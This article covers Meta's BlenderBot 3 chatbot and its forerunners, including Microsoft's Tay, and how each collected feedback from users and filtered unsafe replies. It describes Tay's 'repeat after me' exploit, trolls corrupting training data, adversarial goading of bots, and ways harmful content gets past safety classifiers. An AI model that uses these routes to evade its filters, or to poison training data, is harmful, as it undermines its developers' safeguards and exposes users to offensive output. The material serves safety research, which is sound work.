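# BlenderBot 3: Meta's public chatbot and its attempt to learn from helpful and hostile users

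## Chatbots that learned from the public before 2022

BlenderBot 3 is an English-language chatbot that Meta, formerly Facebook, opened to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. Meta's researchers planned to train later versions on people's conversations with it and their ratings of its replies. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes this plan and the model's design. Microsoft had already released a public chatbot in 2016 and withdrawn it within a day. Facebook's laboratory had spent several years on smaller systems that learned from the people who talked to them.

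A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. It writes a reply by doing this repeatedly. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to make these estimates. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion of them. Developers first train a model on a very large and mixed body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some chatbots are instead retrieval models, which rank a fixed list of ready-made replies and return the top one.

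A classifier is a model that outputs a label instead of a reply. A safety classifier, for example, labels a message safe or unsafe, given the conversation so far. Classifiers and chatbots both need human examples, which researchers have mostly bought from crowdworkers, people paid for each small online task they complete. Researchers call members of the public who choose to talk to a bot "organic users".

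A chatbot can learn from its users in two ways. It can update during use, so that a message typed at noon changes what the bot produces at one o'clock without anyone reviewing the message. Or, in batch retraining, its developers can keep the weights fixed while they collect conversations for weeks or months, then select what they want and train a new version on it. Shuster and colleagues described BlenderBot 3 as an agent that "continually" learns, but a footnote explained that training would take place in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online", so visitors could not change its weights by talking to it.

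### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated the speech of an American teenager for an audience aged 18 to 24. Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). In less than a day the bot posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some denied the Holocaust, and others used slurs or abused women by name. Microsoft took the bot offline shortly after midnight and began deleting the worst tweets.

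Much of the press explained this as learning. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), for example, described Tay as an experiment in "real-time machine learning". The best-documented mechanism is cruder, in that Tay posted whatever a user supplied after writing "repeat after me". A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board with a long record of organised pranks. A thread about Tay opened on 4chan at 11:00, and for several hours its members baited the bot more or less at random, with little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions for it on 4chan.

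The blogger at first believed that Tay had absorbed the dictated text and reused it with other people, but he withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. He had no access to Tay's code, so he could only guess that the command was left over from development. Dictation also does not explain everything Tay said. Asked in an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without anyone having dictated it, that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger read this as an ordinary text generation error, the right kind of sentence with the wrong content, while The Verge took such replies as a sign that Tay was absorbing some of the abuse. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* left open how much Tay had learned from its users. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue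 of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as one in which users skewed the bot's training data, but its entry offers no evidence that would settle the question.

Microsoft's statements do not settle whether Tay had learned to write the tweets. The first, on 24 March, linked them to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published the next day by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, describes "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" on a vulnerability. Lee apologised and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot, but had still made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not name the command or explain whether the attack had changed Tay's model at all. The success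 of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with some 40 million users in China, had led to Tay's launch, and Lee still held that such a system has to meet large numbers of people in public to improve. According to Fortune (2016), Tay came back online only by mistake, during testing on 30 March, and sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private.

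Tay is therefore weaker evidence against learning from the public than its reputation suggests. A bot with frozen weights and a "repeat after me" command would have posted the same dictated slurs. Updating a bot during use is still dangerous, and the blogger quotes a smaller example. A developer found that his chat bot had turned racist within a day or two of going live, and he used his logs to trace the change to one especially vitriolic person. Months later, the bot still occasionally produced slurs.

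### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied partners

Researchers at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research, which later became Meta AI, instead asked what a chatbot could gain from conversations with well-meaning users. Most of a chatbot's conversations take place after its training ends, and they go unused. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" to learn from them.

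After each message from its partner, a classifier estimated how satisfied that person was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, the system stored the person's message as an example of a good reply to what had come before it. Below 0.5, the bot responded "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer as feedback. At intervals the researchers retrained the bot on everything it had gathered, so this too was learning in batches. They left the bot's own lines out of the training targets for good reason. Adding about 32,000 of them, chosen by the classifier as well received, cut the accuracy of a small model from 30.3% to 22.7%. (Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model ranks the reply a human really gave above 19 others drawn at random.)

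Judging satisfaction from the partner's next message worked much better than asking for help whenever the model was uncertain. After only 1,000 training examples, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84, while the best method based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.56. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of problems that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. People can easily show that a reply was bad ("What are you talking about?"), but a model can be confident in a wrong reply, or uncertain because several replies would be suitable.

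The bot gained more when it had less ordinary training data. With 20,000 examples from conversations between humans, adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 pieces of feedback raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 examples, the same additions raised it from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as adding 60,000 stored messages, presumably because each piece of feedback addressed a mistake the bot had just made.

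All of these users, however, were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally. Hancock and colleagues deliberately did not clean the data, and later found that some workers had given poor answers or misunderstood the task. They expected similar noise in most real deployments and relied on the feedback not being random. But a hostile user who repeatedly answered "What should I have said instead?" with an insult would also give the chatbot a pattern it could learn, and nothing in the method would have filtered it out.

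### LIGHT, a game that trained its own characters

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) introduced LIGHT, a text-based medieval fantasy world with 663 locations and 1,755 characters that crowdworkers had helped to create. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues turned it into a free online game and advertised it to the public. The game gave the player a character, a backstory and a place, and a model played the other character. Each side spoke six times. A second model scored each line the player wrote by how likely it was in that context and converted the score into stars, which counted towards a leaderboard. At the end the player could move to a new place, wait for a new character, start again with a new pair of characters or quit.

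By the time the researchers froze the data for their paper, 13,188 people had played, against 1,052 crowdworkers behind the original LIGHT conversations. The training set held 41,131 dialogues. The researchers used only the human lines as examples to imitate, on the assumption that an engaged player writes a sensible line even after a foolish one from the model. They trained three successive versions:

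| Version | Training examples | Accuracy on game conversations | Accuracy on crowdworker conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | about 111,000 from crowdworkers | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| Round 2 | the same, plus 50,982 from players | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| Round 3 | the same, plus a further 180,010 from players | 87.63% | 87.72% |

Nearly all the improvement came on dialogue from the game, which fits the fact that players and crowdworkers wanted to talk about different things. Players wrote "quest" more than five times as often as crowdworkers, and "peasant" half as often. The researchers drew the test only from complete conversations in which the player had earned at least nine stars, so the figures measure how well the model matched its higher-scoring players.

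Players' data was also cheaper than crowdworkers' data. Shuster and colleagues paid for advertisements rather than conversation, and a line from a player cost about a fifth as much as a line from a crowdworker. Reaching 80.63% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with crowdworkers' data as with players' data. The researchers also ran several models side by side and recorded how often players went on to another round, which was between 68% and 75% of the time. Training on game data raised that rate by only 1.3 points, give or take 0.7, while offering players more choices at the end of a round raised it by 3.3 points. Using a model about seven times larger lowered it, and crowdworkers who compared the two models found that the larger one made mistakes less often but was boring more often.

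Role-play made hostility less of a problem, although players still used violent language. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did and "dagger" 6.1 times as often, but they also used more affectionate words, such as "smiles" (12.9 times as often). Shuster and colleagues argued that offence depends on context, so a thief in a story who says he will steal your money is far less offensive than a digital assistant that says the same thing. Playing a character also gave people less reason to reveal personal details. As further protection, a safety classifier checked both sides of the conversation, and the researchers deployed only retrieval models, whose possible replies they could all screen in advance. Players therefore could not make the game's characters say anything new, whereas Tay's users had been able to do this with Tay.

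The researchers also tested removing the lowest-scoring dialogues, but accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%. This result is reassuring about lazy or terse players, but it is weak evidence about people who set out to corrupt a bot, because the score measured how predictable a line was and the game offered such people little reward.

### The first two BlenderBots and the case for going public

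At the same time, the laboratory was building chatbots for conversation about the real world. BlenderBot, published in 2020 with up to 9 billion parameters, generated its own replies. Its developers pre-trained it at a scale that was large for the time, then fine-tuned it on conversations collected for the purpose. They released the model openly, which Google had not done with its comparable chatbot, Meena. BlenderBot 2, published in 2021, could search the internet before replying, so it no longer depended entirely on training data that goes out of date. It also kept a long-term memory of what its partner had told it, stored as written notes, and adding a note did not change the model's weights. BlenderBot 3 kept both abilities.

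The BlenderBot 3 team argued that conversations with paid crowdworkers were no longer enough for bots of this kind. Researchers can publish these conversations, but the budget limits how many they can collect, and the topics follow the researchers' instructions. People who use a bot by choice talk about what interests them, and that changes over time. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) added in a companion paper from the same group, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, that annotators should earn well above the minimum wage and that the pool of available workers may be limited. The BlenderBot 3 team also argued that companies with many such users, such as the makers of voice assistants, rarely let outsiders see the conversations, and it promised to release its own.

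LIGHT was the best evidence that a chatbot could learn from the public, but only part of it applied to BlenderBot 3. LIGHT's low cost included advertising but not machines or staff, and a model with 175 billion parameters is far more expensive to run than the game's retrieval models, the larger of which had 622 million. Its training method, copying the human side of a conversation, works when both parties talk in the same way, as two characters in a story do. But a chatbot trained this way on requests for recipes would learn to ask for recipes rather than provide them. For such conversations, Shuster and colleagues needed other signals, including explicit ratings, which are easier to fake than a whole conversation in character.

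The researchers warned that organic users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some may be hostile, "as in the case of Microsoft's Tay". Ju and colleagues called the two kinds of contributor helpers, who give honest input and correct feedback, and trolls, who are careless, malicious or deliberately wrong. The project kept using these names. With batch retraining, a troll's messages cannot change the bot immediately, but they go into the next version with everyone else's unless somebody finds and removes them.

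## How BlenderBot 3 worked and how it was kept safe

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 was built from OPT-175B, a general language model that Meta had already released to researchers. Meta had pre-trained it on roughly 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, including a large body of Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 4 million examples from some twenty public datasets, mostly crowdworkers' conversations and questions with answers. These included conversations from LIGHT, with some of what the game's players had typed. The researchers used 128 graphics processors and showed the model each example only once, because on a second pass it began to fit the examples too closely. They also built versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. The public website ran the smallest and largest versions at different times.

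### From a message to a reply

BlenderBot 3 produced each reply in several steps, which its developers call modules. One model carried out every step except the web search itself. A code in the input determined which step the model performed, so the same weights generated a search query for one code and a chat message for another.

BlenderBot 3 began its response to a message with two decisions. It used the latest message alone to output "do search" or "do not search", and it used that message and its stored notes to output "access memory" or "do not access memory". The researchers derived training examples for the search decision from data that people had produced for other purposes. Questions from quiz collections served as examples of "do search". Where crowdworkers had chatted with documents at hand, a turn counted as "do search" if the worker had used them. For small talk, the researchers'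 rule of thumb was that any mention of a particular person, place or thing called for a search.

After a "do search" decision, the model wrote a query based on the whole conversation. The system sent the query to Mojeek, an independent British search engine, which returned documents or extracts. The model used these and the conversation to write a "knowledge response", a passage for the reply to draw on. Shuster and colleagues trained this step mainly on passages copied from the documents, because a model that copies is less likely to make things up. One large question set had freely worded answers, so they replaced each answer with the most similar sentence in the documents and dropped the example if no sentence was similar enough. This left 281,658 of 808,731 examples.

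In the Coney Island conversation, the bot drew on a Wikipedia text about the Thunderbolt, an old roller coaster, which said the ride closed in 1982 and stood unused until it was demolished in 2000. The bot brought up the ride but missed that it no longer existed. Copying from a source helps keep a model from inventing facts, but the model can still misread the source.

After each turn in the conversation, the model either wrote a short note for its long-term memory or output "no persona", meaning that there was nothing to keep. From the message "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" it might write "I have a black cat." If a later message led it to output "access memory", the model read the stored notes and picked one to use, so it could mention the cat an hour later. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so when the list of notes grew too long, the system gave it a sample, favouring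 notes that shared keywords with earlier turns.

If the reply needed neither a search nor a memory, the model picked out something already mentioned in the conversation to stay on the subject. Finally, it wrote the reply using the conversation and the passage, note or subject from the earlier steps.

For the decisions and queries, the system always took the most probable next token. It chose the words of the final reply partly at random, because always taking the most likely word tends to make a bot dull. The method, factual nucleus sampling, reduces the randomness as a sentence goes on. At the start of a sentence, the system drew from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. It cut that share by a tenth with each token, down to a minimum of 30%, and returned to 90% for the next sentence. The reasoning is that a random choice late in a sentence, where names and dates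 often fall, is more likely to produce a false statement. Penalties on repeated words kept the bot from repeating itself.

Shuster and colleagues tested whether all this produced a better-informed bot. Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each model and marked every reply:

| Model | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% |
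| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% |
| BlenderBot 3 (175 billion) | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% |

The researchers also asked the bot about topics in the news and compared its answers with those of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered without a web search. Leaving out ties, evaluators found BlenderBot 3's answer more up to date in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%, but more truthful in only 51% and more sensible in 43%. InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing lately, which is uninformative but not false. The researchers also helped BlenderBot 3 by adding "news july 2022" to each of its search queries. Search gave the bot far more to talk about, but the comparison doesn't show that it made the bot more truthful than a cautious model without search.

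### The safety layers

The researchers built one safeguard into the fine-tuning by taking about 6,000 of the 4 million examples from SaFeRDialogues. In these conversations, one speaker says something offensive, the other objects and the first responds gracefully. Shuster and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On SaFeRDialogues conversations kept out of training, the fine-tuned model scored 6.2 and OPT-175B at best 10.7. This shows that the model had learned what a good apology looks like, but that does not prevent it from giving offence in the first place.

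The other safeguards checked messages during the conversation. The main one was a safety classifier, a model separate from the chatbot. Its design followed the work of Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, whose own classifiers had between 256 million and 622 million parameters. The classifier learned from three collections:

- Wikipedia Toxic Comments holds about 150,000 comments in which annotators had marked personal attacks.
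- For Build-It Break-It Fix-It, crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would pass as harmless. The researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and set the workers against the new version. This produced about 16,000 examples.
- For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots and tried to goad them into saying something offensive.

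Bot-Adversarial Dialogue comes closest to what a public chatbot faces. Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 of these conversations, containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those. At first many workers just swore at the bot, which taught the researchers little because existing classifiers already caught swearing. The researchers then changed the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects, after which the workers' messages became less offensive and the bots' replies more offensive. Overall, the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Workers were also more successful at drawing out offensive replies later in a conversation, which the researchers attributed to workers finding the particular bot's weak points.

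Training on these conversations raised a classifier's F1 score on similar ones from about 61 to 80.8 out of 100. A version that saw only the latest message reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the hostile examples and a little from the context. Context can still determine whether a message is harmful. "Of course I would" is harmless in most conversations, but one chatbot in the study gave that answer when asked whether it would kill a person if nobody could see. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the deployed classifier later scored only 51 on real conversations from the BlenderBot 3 website.

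A list of keywords served as a second check. Such a list easily catches plain slurs but misses a great deal. Xu and colleagues had tested two lists, each time forbidding a chatbot to use any word on the list. In replies to Reddit discussions, the share that a classifier labeled offensive fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with the other, because the model still produced offensive replies using permitted words.

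The system also checked for a few specific subjects, such as an intention to self-harm and medical questions about Covid, and answered them with prewritten messages. Changing the subject would be a poor response to somebody in danger, and a wrong answer about an illness can do harm even if it is polite.

The classifier and the keyword list checked each message from the visitor. If neither flagged it, the model drafted a reply, and both checked the draft before it appeared on the screen. If either flagged the message or the draft, the bot changed the subject. In the 2020 design, it did this by asking "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposing a topic drawn at random from 1,087 harmless ones. In one test, a person wrote that they made fun of old people for being gross. The unprotected bot agreed, while the protected one suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

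Xu and colleagues had also tried a polite, empty reply that thanked the person for sharing. Crowdworkers compared bots trained to give either this reply or a non sequitur with the same bot without safety training. They preferred the bot with the empty reply in only 40% of comparisons and the bot with non sequiturs in 46%, a figure within the range of chance. An abrupt new topic at least gives the other person something to answer. But BlenderBot 3 entered a harder setting, because many visitors would be trying to trigger the filter, and a bot that keeps making unrelated suggestions can seem to have stopped following the conversation.

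### Why Meta chose a separate filter

BlenderBot 2 instead used baked-in safety, a method Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 that trains the chatbot itself to give safe replies. Developers run a safety classifier over the training conversations and replace the reply with a non sequitur wherever the classifier flags either the reply or the message before it. The chatbot then learns to change the subject when a conversation turns hostile, and it needs no classifier after training. Deleting the hostile examples would leave the chatbot unprepared for hostility, and chatbots often copy what people write to them.

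Baked-in safety avoids the extra computing power needed to run a second model, and people who download the chatbot can't simply leave it off, as they can a filter. Xu and colleagues also argued that a chatbot should eventually be able to recognise for itself when it is about to say something unsafe. But the filter did better in their own tests. They took 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had been goading a bot, had several systems write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply. All the systems used the same 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison in ordinary conversation, where crowdworkers chose between each protected bot and the unprotected one.

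| System | Replies judged acceptable | Preferred to the unprotected bot |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% | – |
| Baked-in safety, basic classifier | 75.6% | 46% |
| Filter, basic classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Baked-in safety, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 78.3% | 49% |
| Filter, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 83.9% | 51% |
| Filter, classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% |

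None of the preferences differs from an even split by more than chance would explain, so neither method made the bot noticeably duller. In the fairest comparisons, where both methods used the same classifier, the filter led by 11.6 and 5.6 percentage points. The highest score, 94.4%, exaggerates the difference because Xu and colleagues did not bake the classifier behind it into any model. A filter probably does better because it examines the reply the bot is about to send, whereas a model with baked-in safety has to recognise danger from its resemblance to training examples.

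The version of the filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue also rarely interrupted normal conversations, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies. With baked-in safety, developers set the balance between safety and staying on topic during training, and have to retrain the chatbot to change it. As Xu and colleagues increased the weight of the safe examples in one model, its share of non sequiturs in reply to Reddit discussions rose from 0.2% to 66.1%.

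Shuster and colleagues cited these results when they chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3, saying it was safer and kept conversations engaging. The tests used a model about one-sixty-fifth the size, so the gap might differ at 175 billion parameters. A separate classifier also suited a project that planned to learn from its failures, because developers can retrain a small classifier with far less computation than a very large chatbot.

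The choice made the open release riskier. Anyone could download the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3, and Meta offered the largest to approved researchers. People who ran these models without a filter would have no baked-in safety to fall back on. Meta could have combined the two methods, as Xu and colleagues did when they retrained the model in 2023.

### The unfiltered model on Safety Bench

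Before the launch, Shuster and colleagues tested the model without its filter on Safety Bench, a set of tests for conversational models. In the main test, a model replies to four types of messages: safe ones, ones from ordinary noisy chat, unsafe but non-adversarial ones, and adversarial ones, which people wrote to provoke a bad reply. Three automatic tools then check each reply: a list of banned words, a safety classifier and Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

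| Model | Safe | Noisy chat | Unsafe | Adversarial and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 16.1 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 5.0 | 13.3 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| OPT-175B, instructions only | 5.0 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| OPT-175B, instructions and examples | 6.7 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The largest BlenderBot 3 was the safest model tested with well-meaning people and had the lowest rate of bad replies to ordinary unsafe messages. Under deliberate provocation, it did worse than the original BlenderBot. If the test used 180 messages per type, which fits the percentages, BlenderBot 3 gave about 50 bad replies to provocation and the original gave about 29, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. The share of replies flagged as unsafe varied widely by tool, even for the same replies. The classifier flagged 23.9%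 of the large model's replies to adversarial messages, Perspective API 12.2% and the word list 5.0%.

A second test checked whether the model went along with hateful statements. A classifier judged 42.6% of the large BlenderBot 3's replies offensive, against 6.5% for BlenderBot 1. OPT-175B, given only instructions, reached 69.8%, so fine-tuning had greatly reduced the problem, though not to the level of the much smaller BlenderBot 1. Other measures were more mixed. BlenderBot 3 agreed without any negative word more often than BlenderBot 1 (40.8% against 25.3%), but its replies were less often positive in tone (55.5% against 62.9%). BlenderBot 1 tended to make pleasant remarks with few facts in them, which may be harder to turn into something offensive.

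Shuster and colleagues wrote that the raw model's safety "largely" outperformed that of its smaller sibling, OPT-175B, and the original BlenderBot. This was true in friendly conversations but not in hostile ones. In the launch announcement, they described the raw model's safety as level with that of models such as BlenderBot 2. The technical report had left BlenderBot 2 out of its safety tests because of that model's baked-in safety.

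The figures do not measure how often the public website would go wrong, because the test left out the filter that screened replies before visitors saw them. Repeating the test with the filter on would not have given a reliable answer either. One of the three test tools was a safety classifier, and a similar classifier in the filter would have stopped many of the replies that tool flagged. Xu and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a filtered chatbot looks perfect if its own classifier grades it, and that people should judge such systems instead. In the technical report, the evidence on the complete system comes from visitors' complaints about individual replies.

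### What the filters let through

A safety classifier estimates whether a message is offensive but cannot check whether it is true, so it was not equipped to catch the Thunderbolt reply or another in which BlenderBot 3 claimed to have taste buds. The search steps and the sampling method were meant to make false statements less likely, but neither checked the finished reply. Searching helped only when the model searched, found a suitable page and read it correctly. The classifier also could not check the bot's claims about itself. In one conversation BlenderBot 3 expressed surprise at being a bot, and in another it discussed whether it was sentient. The researchers pointed out that it can appear sentient by imitating the people who wrote its training data.

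Unwelcome opinions are even harder to filter, because people can express them politely. Xu and colleagues tested their filter, which was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, with the question "Do you have a least favorite country?" The bot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. It answered the question about killing someone unseen by saying that it was a tough question and that it was not sure it could do it. Neither reply contained an insult, a threat or a rude word, and the filter let both through.

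The 2020 study had tested a topic classifier that steered the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual or romantic subjects, because the ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of messages from conversations on those subjects. Adding the topic classifier to the best filter raised the bot's share of acceptable replies from 94.4% to 96.6%. But a bot with the topic classifier alone changed the subject in 8% of its replies during normal conversation, and crowdworkers preferred it to the unprotected bot in only 37% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore recommended the safety classifier for deployment. Shuster and colleagues mention explicit checks for self-harm and medical issues in BlenderBot 3, but not for politics. A calm remark about a politician could pass as long as its wording did not resemble abuse.

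What counts as offensive also depends on who is reading. English speakers in the United States labelled the data for the 2020 study, and the researchers relied on agreement among several labellers, which they acknowledged could miss remarks that offend only a minority. Shuster and colleagues published two BlenderBot 3 conversations that the filters had not caught, one about virtual reality with a reply that might offend the other person and one about kidney transplants.

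A filter that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect that a model treats groups differently across thousands of conversations. The researchers also tested for such differences with HolisticBias, which puts different descriptions of people, such as nationalities or religions, into the same sentence and checks whether the model rates some versions as less likely than others. For the large BlenderBot 3, 74% of pairs of descriptions showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 73% for OPT-175B, so fine-tuning had barely changed the result.

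### What visitors saw and what they could report

Since some bad replies would always get through, the website asked visitors to point them out. Visitors first saw a page describing the research and had to accept its terms. Joelle Pineau, who headed the laboratory, summarised these in a note added to Shuster and colleagues' launch post. Visitors had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only and might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to deliberately provoke it into offensive statements. The project still expected trolls, and such a condition mainly sets out what the company considers misuse. Visitors also agreed to leave personal information out of their conversations, according to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues.

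The terms allowed Meta to publish selected conversations for research after removing identifying details. A box on the chat page, "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research", was ticked by default, and visitors who did not want Meta to record a conversation had to untick it. Such defaults produce more data than asking people to opt in, but they also include people who never thought about whether to share their conversations.

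Visitors could click on one of the bot's messages to see how the system had produced it, including the search query, the page it had used and the passage the model had taken from that page. In the Thunderbolt case, this would have let a visitor see that the bot had misread a correct source. A separate "Look Inside" page listed the notes in long-term memory, both about the visitor and about the bot's invented personality. Shuster and colleagues describe these notes as what the bot "has learned so far", which could suggest to visitors that they were training it as they typed. The site also showed when the system had detected and avoided an inappropriate reply, so visitors could tell a deliberate change of subject from a confused one.

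Next to each message were a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons:

- Off Topic / Ignoring me
- Nonsensical / Incorrect
- Rude / Inappropriate
- Looks like Spam / Ads
- Other

The menu was quick to use, but its categories were broad. "Nonsensical / Incorrect" covered both gibberish and fluent false statements, which have different causes. None of the reasons fitted a political opinion that a visitor found objectionable but not rude. Visitors could also report a non sequitur as off topic even when it had worked as intended.

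After the visitor chose a reason, the bot apologised with a ready-made sentence. Sometimes it also asked what it could have done better, much as the self-feeding chatbot had done in 2019, and the visitor could answer in their own words. They could explain, for example, that the Thunderbolt no longer existed, which they couldn't do by choosing from the menu. But writing an answer took more effort than a click, and Shuster and colleagues worried that asking for detailed feedback would discourage people from using the bot and leave the project with less data.

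## Which kinds of feedback improved the model in tests before launch

The value of asking visitors for more than a click depended on how much more a model would learn from their answers. Before the launch, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of feedback and several ways of training on them in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. The "deployment" in the title was on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rather than on the public website, and everyone who talked to the bots was a paid crowdworker in the United States.

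### The FITS conversations

The researchers first asked 152 workers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. Each worker named a topic, three tasks and a way of telling whether the bot had completed them. This produced 1,108 tasks. One worker wanted to find small hypoallergenic dog breeds. Another wanted help choosing gravel for a driveway and expected the bot to first ask about the driveway's length and the budget.

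Workers then picked one of two randomly chosen tasks and asked a bot for help. After each reply, they marked it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. If it was unsatisfactory, they explained what was wrong in their own words and chose whether the fault was in the search query, the use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the fault, they wrote a better query, selected the relevant part of the search results, or wrote a better reply.

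The paper illustrates this with the question "What's happening in F1 these days?" The bot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The person objects that this is the wrong F1 and suggests searching for "Formula 1 news". On its next turn, the bot had to use the worker's query or chosen passage. If the worker had rewritten the reply, the conversation continued as if the bot had written the new version. Without these rules, a weak bot could have stayed stuck on its first mistake, leaving workers nothing else to rate.

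The researchers named the dataset Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search, or FITS. They report over 14,000 conversations and 210,000 messages, which roughly matches the training portions alone. With the validation and test portions, the dataset has about 22,000 conversations and 317,000 messages, half of them from bots. In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) add that collection took about six months and involved more than 700 workers. About 70% of the data came from versions of BlenderBot 2 and another 25% from versions of SeeKeR, an earlier Meta system that, like BlenderBot 3, writes a passage based on search results before it replies.

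The researchers collected feedback in two rounds. In the first, workers talked to existing bots. The researchers then trained new versions on that feedback and had workers talk to those in the second round. No bot's weights changed during a conversation.

In the first round's training data, workers approved 52% of replies. They attributed the problem to the search query in 13% of replies, to the use of the search results in 18%, and to something else in 17%. Nearly two thirds of the faults therefore arose before the bot began its final reply, so correcting only the reply would not have shown the model where it had gone wrong.

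Even paid workers gave imperfect guidance. Other workers judged that the bot had completed the task in 90.4% of conversations, but ideal guidance should have brought this to 100%, because each correction moved the conversation forward.

### From feedback to training

A corrected reply is the easiest feedback to use. The researchers fine-tuned the model to produce it in the same context, and could add the bot's own approved replies as further examples. Similarly, a better search query can be used to train the query step, and a better passage to train the step that reads the search results. SeeKeR already had a separate step for writing such passages. BlenderBot 2 did not, so the researchers trained it to write them as an extra task, with special tokens to distinguish them from ordinary replies.

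They treated free-text feedback similarly, training the model to predict the person's complaint. The 2019 self-feeding chatbot was trained the same way. This method teaches the model less directly, because a complaint like "that was the wrong F1" doesn't contain the right answer.

A thumbs-down contains no text to imitate, so the researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, a classifier with 311 million parameters that predicts from the conversation whether a person would be satisfied with a reply. They used it in two ways. In reranking, the chatbot drafts several replies and the system sends the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the chatbot unchanged and fails when every draft is bad. In reward-based learning, the chatbot drafts replies to conversations in the training data, and the researchers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring drafts.

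### DIRECTOR

Ordinary language-model training makes every text in the training set more likely, so it cannot use replies that people disliked. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) built a classifier into the language model so that it could also learn from bad examples.

The last part of a language model, its head, turns the output of the earlier layers into probabilities for the next token. DIRECTOR adds a second head that takes the same output and estimates, for each possible next token, the probability that the text would still belong to a desired class, such as "satisfactory", if that token came next. These estimates are independent of one another and, unlike the next-token probabilities, need not add up to 1.

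During training, the researchers alternate between ordinary text, which trains the language-modelling head, and labelled text, which trains the classifier head. Both kinds also adjust the shared layers. The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the language-modelling loss plus γ times the classification loss, where γ sets the weight of the classifier. When the model writes, it combines the two heads at every token:

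P(xₜ) = (1/Z) × P_LM(xₜ) × P_class(yₜ = c)^γ

Here xₜ is a candidate for the next token, P_LM is its probability from the language-modelling head, and P_class is the classifier's probability that the label yₜ is the desired class c. Dividing by Z makes the final probabilities sum to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a token given the desired label is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability of that label given the token.

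Suppose that, in answer to the question about F1, a bot has written "F1 is a" and has three possible next words. With invented numbers and γ set to 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Language-modelling head | Classifier head | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
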